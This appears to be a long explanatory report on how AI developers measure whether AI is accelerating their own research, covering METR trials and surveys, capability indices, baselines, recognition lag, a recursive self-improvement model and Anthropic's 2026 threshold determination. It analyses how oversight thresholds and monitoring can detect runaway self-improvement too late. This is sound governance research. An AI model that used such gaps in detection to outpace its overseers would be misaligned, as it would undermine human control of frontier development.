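The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The projects were mature and had high standards, the developers knew them very well, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. The tools date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps researchers now. But even after weeks of using AI, the developers were wrong about whether it helped them at all, which is a problem for any threshold that relies on asking staff how much AI helps them.

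METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Other participants ran several AI agents at once, which made the hours they recorded for each task unreliable.

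METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause material acceleration, but this kind of trial has become unreliable. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer developers will agree to work without it, so the trials become less reliable as the speed-up approaches a level that matters for a threshold.

METR has tried methods that take less work. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts of seven employees working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only tasks that people had chosen to do with AI, so they are closer to an upper bound on productivity uplift than to an estimate of it.

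In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3x faster, but the medians for value were only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Respondents put their March 2025 uplift in value at 1.3x, although METR's trial had measured a slowdown among a different group at about that time. METR's own employees gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may well be skewed.

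METR still recommends that AI companies use such surveys alongside other evidence. It advises them to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than individual staff. Engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work would probably cross any given threshold too early.

### Choosing a measure of progress

The company's research speed-up is more directly related to the danger than anything its staff can report about themselves, because safeguards have to keep pace with the models. Calculating that speed-up requires choosing a unit of progress.

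One candidate is effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency in the same way as Anthropic's effective scaling. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used it to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress, measured over two years, for a panel of forecasters. Some of them still seem to have understood the question differently. A more serious weakness is that a company can raise effective compute by spending more money, without any change in its research. In Anthropic's example, where both compute and efficiency triple in a baseline year, a company could reach the required 81x just by buying 27 times as much compute, even if its researchers worked no faster than before.

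Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance, so it leaves out hardware. It would be a natural unit for research progress if anyone could measure it well. Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for efficiency gains to halve the compute needed for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that range, efficiency could be improving more than sixfold a year or less than twofold.

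The forum post that criticises OpenAI's undefined "generational improvement" uses this interval to argue that a fivefold acceleration over several months might be within the measurement error. That slightly overstates the error for pre-training. If one estimate fell at each end of the interval, an unchanged trend would look like a 3.2x speed-up, which could be mistaken for a doubling but not for a fivefold acceleration. However, Epoch's interval is based on many years of models, and an estimate from a few months of data would be much less certain. Recent gains have also come largely from post-training, such as reinforcement learning, where estimates are even less precise. The post's objection therefore holds, and it is even stronger against a threshold of 2x.

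The post suggests that OpenAI could instead commit to a fivefold acceleration in the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon had doubled every five months in the baseline period, it would have to double every month. This test would at least be definite, but METR reported in early 2026 that its tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation (METR, 2026), because an AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix. To convert the horizon into a degree of automation, METR would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the work themselves.

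Automatically scored tests can also overstate models' abilities. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, so no single test matters too much. But its points, unlike metres, are not a fixed unit. Their spacing depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a gain of 20 points a year need not be twice as much progress as a gain of 10. Two indices can also disagree about the same period. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares Epoch's index with Anthropic's and guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, since those coding skills matter more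 for a feedback loop in AI research. Weighting an index towards the relevant skills makes sense, but a developer that builds its own index also decides what counts as progress.

Instead of testing models, one can count what people discover with them. METR's study of discovery rates looked for changes in pace around January 2026, in three fields:

- In cybersecurity, the pace rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited grew much more slowly.
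- In mathematics, there was probably some acceleration. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, and AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, but METR considers this weak evidence.
- In algorithms, none of the seven series showed a clear acceleration. One was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which AI had made five contributions.

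The last result is the most relevant to AI research, and METR finds it puzzling because AI companies keep announcing that their models have found improvements. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that algorithms may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. If they are, public counts will miss the acceleration that a threshold is meant to detect. A company could run the same count on its internal discoveries, but it would still need to judge how much each one was worth.

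### The same facts against different baselines

After choosing a unit, a developer still needs a baseline. Suppose a company's best models now gain 20 points a year on some index. They gained an average of 8 points a year in 2018–2024, and 12 a year in their fastest period before AI contributed significantly. The company estimates that without AI's help they would now gain 9.

| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up | At least 2x? |
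|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2018–2024 | 8 | 2.5x | Yes |
| Fastest earlier period | 12 | 1.7x | No |
| Estimated rate today without AI | 9 | 2.2x | Yes |

The company would meet the speed condition in Anthropic's February and April 2026 wordings, but not in the July wording, which also requires double the fastest earlier rate. In October 2026, METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about 1.9x, close enough to 2x for the choice of baseline to determine whether the condition is met.

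Real baselines vary in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Today's pace looks fast against a baseline from before these models, and more ordinary against one that includes them. The older baseline shows how much faster safeguards now have to improve, while the newer one is better for detecting a further change due to AI research.

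The rule for attributing progress to AI matters as much. Suppose a company's compute doubles and AI also doubles what its researchers get done. With the simple production function from earlier, the pace of progress becomes (2 × 2)^0.5, or 2x. The company has crossed a 2x threshold if the rule counts the total pace, or if it requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling. But if AI must double the pace by itself, the company is only at 2^0.5, or 1.41x.

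No calculation can fully separate AI's contribution from that of compute, either. In this example, AI alone would add 0.41 to the baseline rate of 1, and so would the extra compute. The remaining 0.17 appears only when both are present. AI also increases the compute available to a company. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. An evaluator who subtracts all growth in compute before measuring AI's contribution therefore subtracts some of that contribution too.

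Direct records of AI's role don't solve this. Through mid-August 2026, Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of them were credited even partly to AI. Someone could attribute almost none of the rise to AI by counting only credited discoveries, or nearly all of it by comparing the totals.

A strict attribution rule can also hide a large acceleration. Kwa considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while the uplift its researchers get from AI reaches 3.5x. With Greenblatt's exponents, research would then advance about 5.1 times as fast as at the start, but AI would account for only 2x, so a 2x threshold that counted only AI's contribution would not be crossed until then. AI's contribution is the better guide to whether a feedback loop has begun, but the total speed-up matters more to the people who have to test and secure the models,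 because a fivefold pace leaves them a fifth of the time whatever its cause.

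## How much progress can pass before a crossing is recognised?

Research continues while a company works out whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, that research is already going faster than usual, so progress that would normally take years can happen during a delay of a few months.

### Where the time goes

The recognition lag, the time between a crossing and its recognition, has up to three parts. Some definitions require an observation window, a period for which the speed-up must last. Evaluators then need time to test models and analyse the results, and the people in charge need time to review the findings and decide.

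Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated evaluations on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include tests by outside specialists. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Because the procedure starts from tests of a single model, it works better for a threshold defined by a skill than for one defined by the pace of progress.

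Astra, which reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in 2026, is one example of how long these steps can take. OpenAI spent 25 days gathering more evidence and running more evaluations between its first warning in August and its confirmation. Those 25 days don't include the testing before the warning, and this threshold required no observation window.

The cost of such a delay depends on how fast research is going. The progress that a company makes before it recognises a crossing is the speed-up summed over the lag:

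unrecognised progress = average speed-up during the lag × length of the lag

For example, if research runs at twice the baseline rate for three months and four times the baseline rate for the next three, the company makes 6 + 12 = 18 months of baseline progress in half a year. If research runs at a constant five times the baseline rate, the company makes 125 days of baseline progress, or about four months, during a 25-day lag.

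### "Several months" at five times the speed

In OpenAI's example for its Critical threshold, a model generation takes four weeks instead of the roughly 20 it took in 2024, and the company can sustain this pace for several months. If "several months" means 26 weeks, the company completes 6.5 generations during the observation window alone. At the 2024 rate, that much progress would take about 130 weeks, or 2.5 years. If "several months" means 13 weeks, the company completes 3.25 generations, which would take about 1.25 years at the 2024 rate.

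These figures assume that the speed-up stays at exactly 5x, which is optimistic if better models keep making research faster. Suppose instead that it starts at 5x and doubles every six months. It then reaches 10x by the end of the 26 weeks, and the total is the area under a rising curve:

5 × (0.5 ÷ ln 2) ≈ 3.6 years of progress at the 2024 rate

That comes to about 9 generations. These totals follow from OpenAI's four-week example and an assumed window, and OpenAI has not published any of them. The six-month doubling time is only an illustration.

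The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar calculation to argue that the threshold "fires too late". It takes "several months" to mean six, assumes a constant 5x speed-up and arrives at roughly 3 years of progress. Six months at 5x is 2.5 years, but the post leaves out the time for testing and review. Adding 25 days for this at 5x would bring the total to 2.8 years. The post also expects the speed-up to reach 10x or 20x quickly, which would make 3 years too low.

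According to the post, OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is unlikely to give an earlier warning. The post interprets "superhuman" to mean that the agent would already do AI research better than the best humans, so the warning would come too late to act on.

OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes sandboxing models during research and closely monitoring their behaviour during internal deployment. The company can do both without first establishing a fivefold speed-up. But OpenAI has promised to halt development only at Critical, so preparing early does not make the halt come sooner. The post is therefore right that a company relying on the lagging indicator to decide when to stop would stop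 several generations late.

### A lower factor with a longer window

Anthropic's February 2026 threshold had a lower factor, 2x. Suppose a company had to observe such a doubling for a full year. The table shows how much baseline progress would pass during the observation window alone, treating the baselines as equivalent.

| Test | Speed-up stays constant | Speed-up doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
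| 5x for 13 weeks | 1.25 years | 1.5 years |
| 5x for 26 weeks | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 2x for 52 weeks | 2 years | 4.3 years |

If AI research runs at a constant 2x its normal speed and a crossing takes a year to recognise, two years' worth of progress passes in that time. This is almost as much as the 2.5 years' worth that passes in a six-month delay at 5x. If the speed-up instead doubles every six months, more progress passes in the year that starts at 2x than in the six months that start at 5x, because research is running at 8x by the end of that year.

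The test at 2x starts earlier, but its window is twice as long. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it takes about eight months to rise from 2x to 5x. A company that has to observe a full year would recognise the crossing 12 months after research reaches 2x, while a company that waits for six months at 5x or more would recognise it after about 14. The lower factor therefore gains only about two months of warning.

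A threshold based on a single model's score, such as the perplexity thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, needs no observation window. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity progress over time, which would let outsiders see when it is nearing a threshold.

### One large jump or a faster trend?

Developers could shorten the observation window, but they would then have fewer models to judge from. Even at four weeks per generation, a 13-week window includes only three finished generations. With so few models and uncertain scores, one unusually good model looks much like a faster trend.

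Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The model scored unusually high on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks. To measure the acceleration, Anthropic split the scores of its best models into an earlier and a later period and fitted a straight line to each. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break.

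The highest ratio came from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview. The later line is then fitted to only two models, so one good result determines its slope.

An invented example shows how long the confusion can last. A company releases a model every two months, and each scores 2.5 points higher than the last on some index, a gain of 15 points a year. In one case, a single model gains 8 points and its successors go back to gaining 2.5. In the other, the pace doubles, and every model from then on gains 5.

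| Months since the old trend ended | Gain after a single jump | Apparent speed-up | Gain after a real doubling | Actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.2x | 5 | 2x |
| 4 | 10.5 | 2.1x | 10 | 2x |
| 6 | 13 | 1.7x | 15 | 2x |
| 8 | 15.5 | 1.6x | 20 | 2x |
| 10 | 18 | 1.4x | 25 | 2x |

After two months, the single jump looks like a larger acceleration than the doubling, and after four months the two are almost identical. If each total could be wrong by 3 points in either direction, the two ranges overlap for the first ten months. By then, a company whose rate of progress had really doubled would have made as much progress as it would in 20 months at the baseline rate.

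Mythos Preview's score was quite uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's dataset were too easy for the model, so few of them could measure how capable it was. Anthropic also acknowledged that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Todd describes the resulting dispute. Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index were on trend. Those estimates came from converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they weren't a separate measurement.

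Todd considered four explanations for the apparent acceleration. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos Preview's price was about five times higher, which suggested a much larger model. AI might also be learning general skills that would keep it improving faster on long tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd found a fluke or a one-off increase in compute most plausible but couldn't rule out the others. He wanted to see, among other things, whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Waiting for those releases is a reasonable way to avoid a false conclusion, but it adds months to the recognition lag.

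Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 didn't change the measured acceleration, because Anthropic's method excludes any model that doesn't beat the company's previous best. The rule makes sense for a company that also releases smaller models, but it means an apparent acceleration can't shrink until a better model comes out.

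Waiting does help avoid false alarms, which can use a lot of resources. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Even a perfect index would recognise a crossing late because, as Anthropic noted, it measures past progress, while the threshold concerns what comes next. The scores up to Mythos Preview reflected research that people had done with earlier models, and Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. Any contribution from Mythos Preview could appear only in later models.

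### Feedback before visible acceleration

The process driving a speed-up may begin well before the speed-up reaches 2x or 5x. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI research as a feedback loop and looks for the point at which it becomes self-amplifying.

In his model, a small improvement in AI has two effects on later research. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but the next improvement is harder to find because they have already used up an easier one. The recursive reproduction number, R, compares the two:

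R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a, the recursive gain, measures how strongly an improvement could raise research productivity. What Burtsev calls operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that remains after evaluation, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder.

Suppose an improvement could make a company's research 3% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people can't check the AI's ideas fast enough. The improvement also makes further research 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive development cycles. If the company speeds up its checks so that 80% of the gain gets through, R rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, just as an epidemic spreads when each infected person infects more than one other. R passes 1 because the company checks ideas faster, even though its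 models are no more capable.

The pace of research changes gradually as R passes 1. At exactly 1, the effect of an improvement stays constant, and slightly above 1 it grows very slowly. Growth also depends on how long an improvement takes to become a better research tool, which Burtsev assumes to be half a year. Even with unlimited research capacity, the effect can grow by a factor of only R in that time. At R = 1.2 it would take almost two years to double, and longer with realistic capacity.

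Rapid progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, either. More staff or more chips speed up research, but in the basic model they don't change R. So a company with plenty of both could make faster progress with an R of 0.8 than a smaller company with an R of 1.2.

Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback and a baseline without feedback. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and superintelligence at two points on a scale of capability. The values of R below follow from his formula, and the years are his results.

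| Scenario | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the transient takeoff, R is well above 1 from the beginning, yet research starts at the same pace as in the baseline without feedback. Solving Burtsev's equation numerically shows roughly when research would cross a 2x threshold. Research reaches double the pace expected without feedback after just under five years, and double its own starting pace after about seven. AGI follows little more than a year later. A developer that required both doublings, as Anthropic has since July 2026, would spend most of the period before AGI below its threshold.

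However, R = 1 would be a poor threshold by itself. Under weak supercriticality, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, as further progress becomes harder. Under smooth scaling, R never gets close to 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fall roughly within the range of expert surveys and placed AGI and superintelligence at illustrative points on his scale. He also assumed a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve, although a scientific breakthrough could move it. No direct estimates exist for the recursive gain, how fast research gets harder or how quickly operational closure rises as AI improves, so he picked values that produce clearly different outcomes.

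The distinction between fast research and self-amplifying research doesn't depend on those values. Burtsev notes that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) independently derives a closely related condition from economic elasticities. The paper also lists evidence that AI already contributes to AI research, such as OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, but it doesn't measure how much one improvement contributes to the next.

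To estimate R, a developer would have to measure both that contribution and how much harder research had become over successive development cycles. Measuring just two half-year cycles would take a year. Changes in R may be detectable before the most visible acceleration, as Burtsev hopes, but a threshold based on R would still have a recognition lag.

A company that measured only its own R could also miss the crossing. Companies share scientific information, reuse software and hire from the same pool of researchers, so improvements at one spread to others. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain 0.4 from the other's. Their combined R is 1.1, so the feedback amplifies itself even though neither company's own R is above 1.

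## What happened when Anthropic approached its own threshold in 2026?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It did so in an amendment to its registration statement, the document US law requires before such a sale. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than 2x. METR had spent most of the intervening period examining the company's internal data, and it thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

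The main estimates and statements came out in this order. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate or statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's August risk report | Acceleration of less than 2x |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |
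| 26 October | Registration statement | Anthropic may recognise an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened; Anthropic may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9x since October 2025 |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's private figures imply 1.97x; a crossing by 15 July is plausible |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
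| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects |

### A weak case for a correct conclusion

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of this evidence was not public.

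METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. It mostly criticised the survey, saying that Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions poorly and offered answer options that were too coarse. METR had also found in its own research that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

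METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6: its own evaluations of the model, and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The conclusion was therefore sound, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after people had used the model for a while. That delay was acceptable for a model that turned out to be well below the threshold, but such evidence would have come too late for a model above it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

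### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July and assesses the company against the stricter wording of the threshold that took effect on 8 July. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, says that a month between the end of that period and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. At 1.9 times the baseline rate of progress, a company makes about two months of baseline progress in that month.

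Anthropic's position had changed a good deal since February. It now said that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) interprets the company as less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

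In the report, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had become "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" up to July. An acceleration can thus begin for ordinary reasons and continue because of AI. AI-driven acceleration is then harder to recognise, because the pace doesn't visibly change when AI becomes the cause.

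The estimates rose over the following weeks. In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7x. Part of the rise probably came from better data, and the first figure is only a lower limit. METR later estimated 1.9x, which is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The system cards alone therefore showed a lower speed-up than the company's newest models implied.

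### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on their assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", according to ETV Bharat.

In thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, long quotations from METR describe what it could examine. Anthropic provided:

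- benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one;
- historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms and its use of computing power for training;
- staff numbers, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code that teams produced and the amount of computing power that AI agents used;
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

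METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with the two it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it made extensive redactions to METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could still say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

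#### The pace of progress

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8 times).

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

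METR had not expected to find an acceleration, which makes its report of one somewhat more convincing. Research tends to get harder, and past progress had depended on growth in computing power, so METR thought a clear acceleration would need an unusual increase in something else. METR's summary, available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains this reasoning and adds that team members still disagreed after seeing the internal data.

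#### The role of AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but no faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), the podcast host adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

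Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity in informal Slack polls. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace of research. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a true 12x uplift in productivity would make research about 3.9 times as fast, twice the speed-up that METR measured. Either the staff overestimated their productivity or other constraints offset most of the gain. The increase between the two polls still suggests that the newer models helped more, even if neither poll's figure is reliable.

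#### Possible bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything that might soon hold back progress. This matters because the policy requires that greater acceleration be likely. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

That isn't evidence that no bottleneck exists. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR said it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside researchers can't check whether METR missed something.

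### Had progress really doubled?

The 1.9x speed-up cannot be compared directly with the 2x threshold, because METR measured Anthropic's pace against its past pace, while the policy requires a comparison with the pace that Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. METR's two central figures allow a rough conversion.

Let the pace before October 2025 be 1. The pace is now 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of this increase, it adds 0.72, and everything else adds 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so

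speed-up over the pace without AI = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6x

On these figures, Anthropic was clearly short of a doubling. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7x for the pace to be double what it would be without AI. But 2.7x is within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x.

METR did not publish this calculation, and the result could be too low or too high. If AI already contributed to progress before October 2025, or if research would have slowed down without it, the true ratio is higher than 1.6x. The policy also compares progress with the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly, which could make the threshold harder to reach. METR noted that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case 1.9x partly reflects a low baseline.

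Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and reached the opposite conclusion, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR found that the acceleration could well continue, so her view is easier to defend if expectations count than if only the measured pace does.

#### The situation on 15 July

On 5 November, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers the August report and the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold" by 15 July.

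METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report, and calculated that the figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The public statement of "less than a factor of 2" is consistent with that figure but also with 1.2x, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone judging how close the company is to its threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

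Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR said only that a crossing was plausible. The drop from 1.97x in July to 1.9x in October doesn't mean that progress had slowed, because METR calculated the two figures from different data and the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty of either.

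METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Both thought the risk was low, and they mostly agreed on which side of the threshold the company probably was. They disagreed about how much doubt Anthropic should have expressed publicly.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared the three versions' statements about the pace of AI development.

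In the first version, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, admitting that this had already happened at least once. The admission was still there on 10 November.

Also on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was referring to its assessment of future models and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

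One week later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The company wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff, which is the other way to reach the threshold.

The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amendment that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The amendment dropped the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model. It also set the share price range at $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

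The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the system card concerns what one model can do and the determination concerns where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

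Anthropic did not explain why it changed its wording between the three versions. METR's findings are one possible reason. Anthropic had to read METR's report to redact it, so it probably knew the main results before they came out on 5 November. The sale of shares may also have influenced the wording. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which is mainly about financial information, explains that SEC staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks, but that other changes reflect new developments or management's choices.

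Companies also have a legal reason to disclose a risk that might later harm investors, even if they think it is small, so the determination may reflect some legal caution as well as a technical finding. Legal caution does not easily explain the admission about the past, because Anthropic stated it as something that had happened.

Anthropic did not say which acceleration it had missed, but the one METR dates to October 2025 is an obvious candidate. Anthropic published its measurement of a steeper trend with Mythos Preview about six months later, in April 2026, though it may have noticed the change earlier.

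### How long was the recognition lag?

The length of the lag depends on when the crossing happened, which nobody knows. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took at least 118 days to recognise this. At 1.9x, the company made about 224 days of baseline progress in that time, or a little over seven months. METR's confidence interval gives a range:

| Average speed-up over the 118 days | Baseline progress before the determination |
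|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.8 months |
| 1.9x | 7.4 months |
| 2.8x | 10.9 months |

The first 30 of those days passed between the end of the period covered by the August report and the report's publication. METR published its findings 83 days later, and Anthropic disclosed its determination five days after that. Anthropic kept training models throughout. Two unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between August and October, and the company also released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If the threshold had required stronger safeguards to be ready before Anthropic trained its next leading model, the company would have missed that deadline at least twice.

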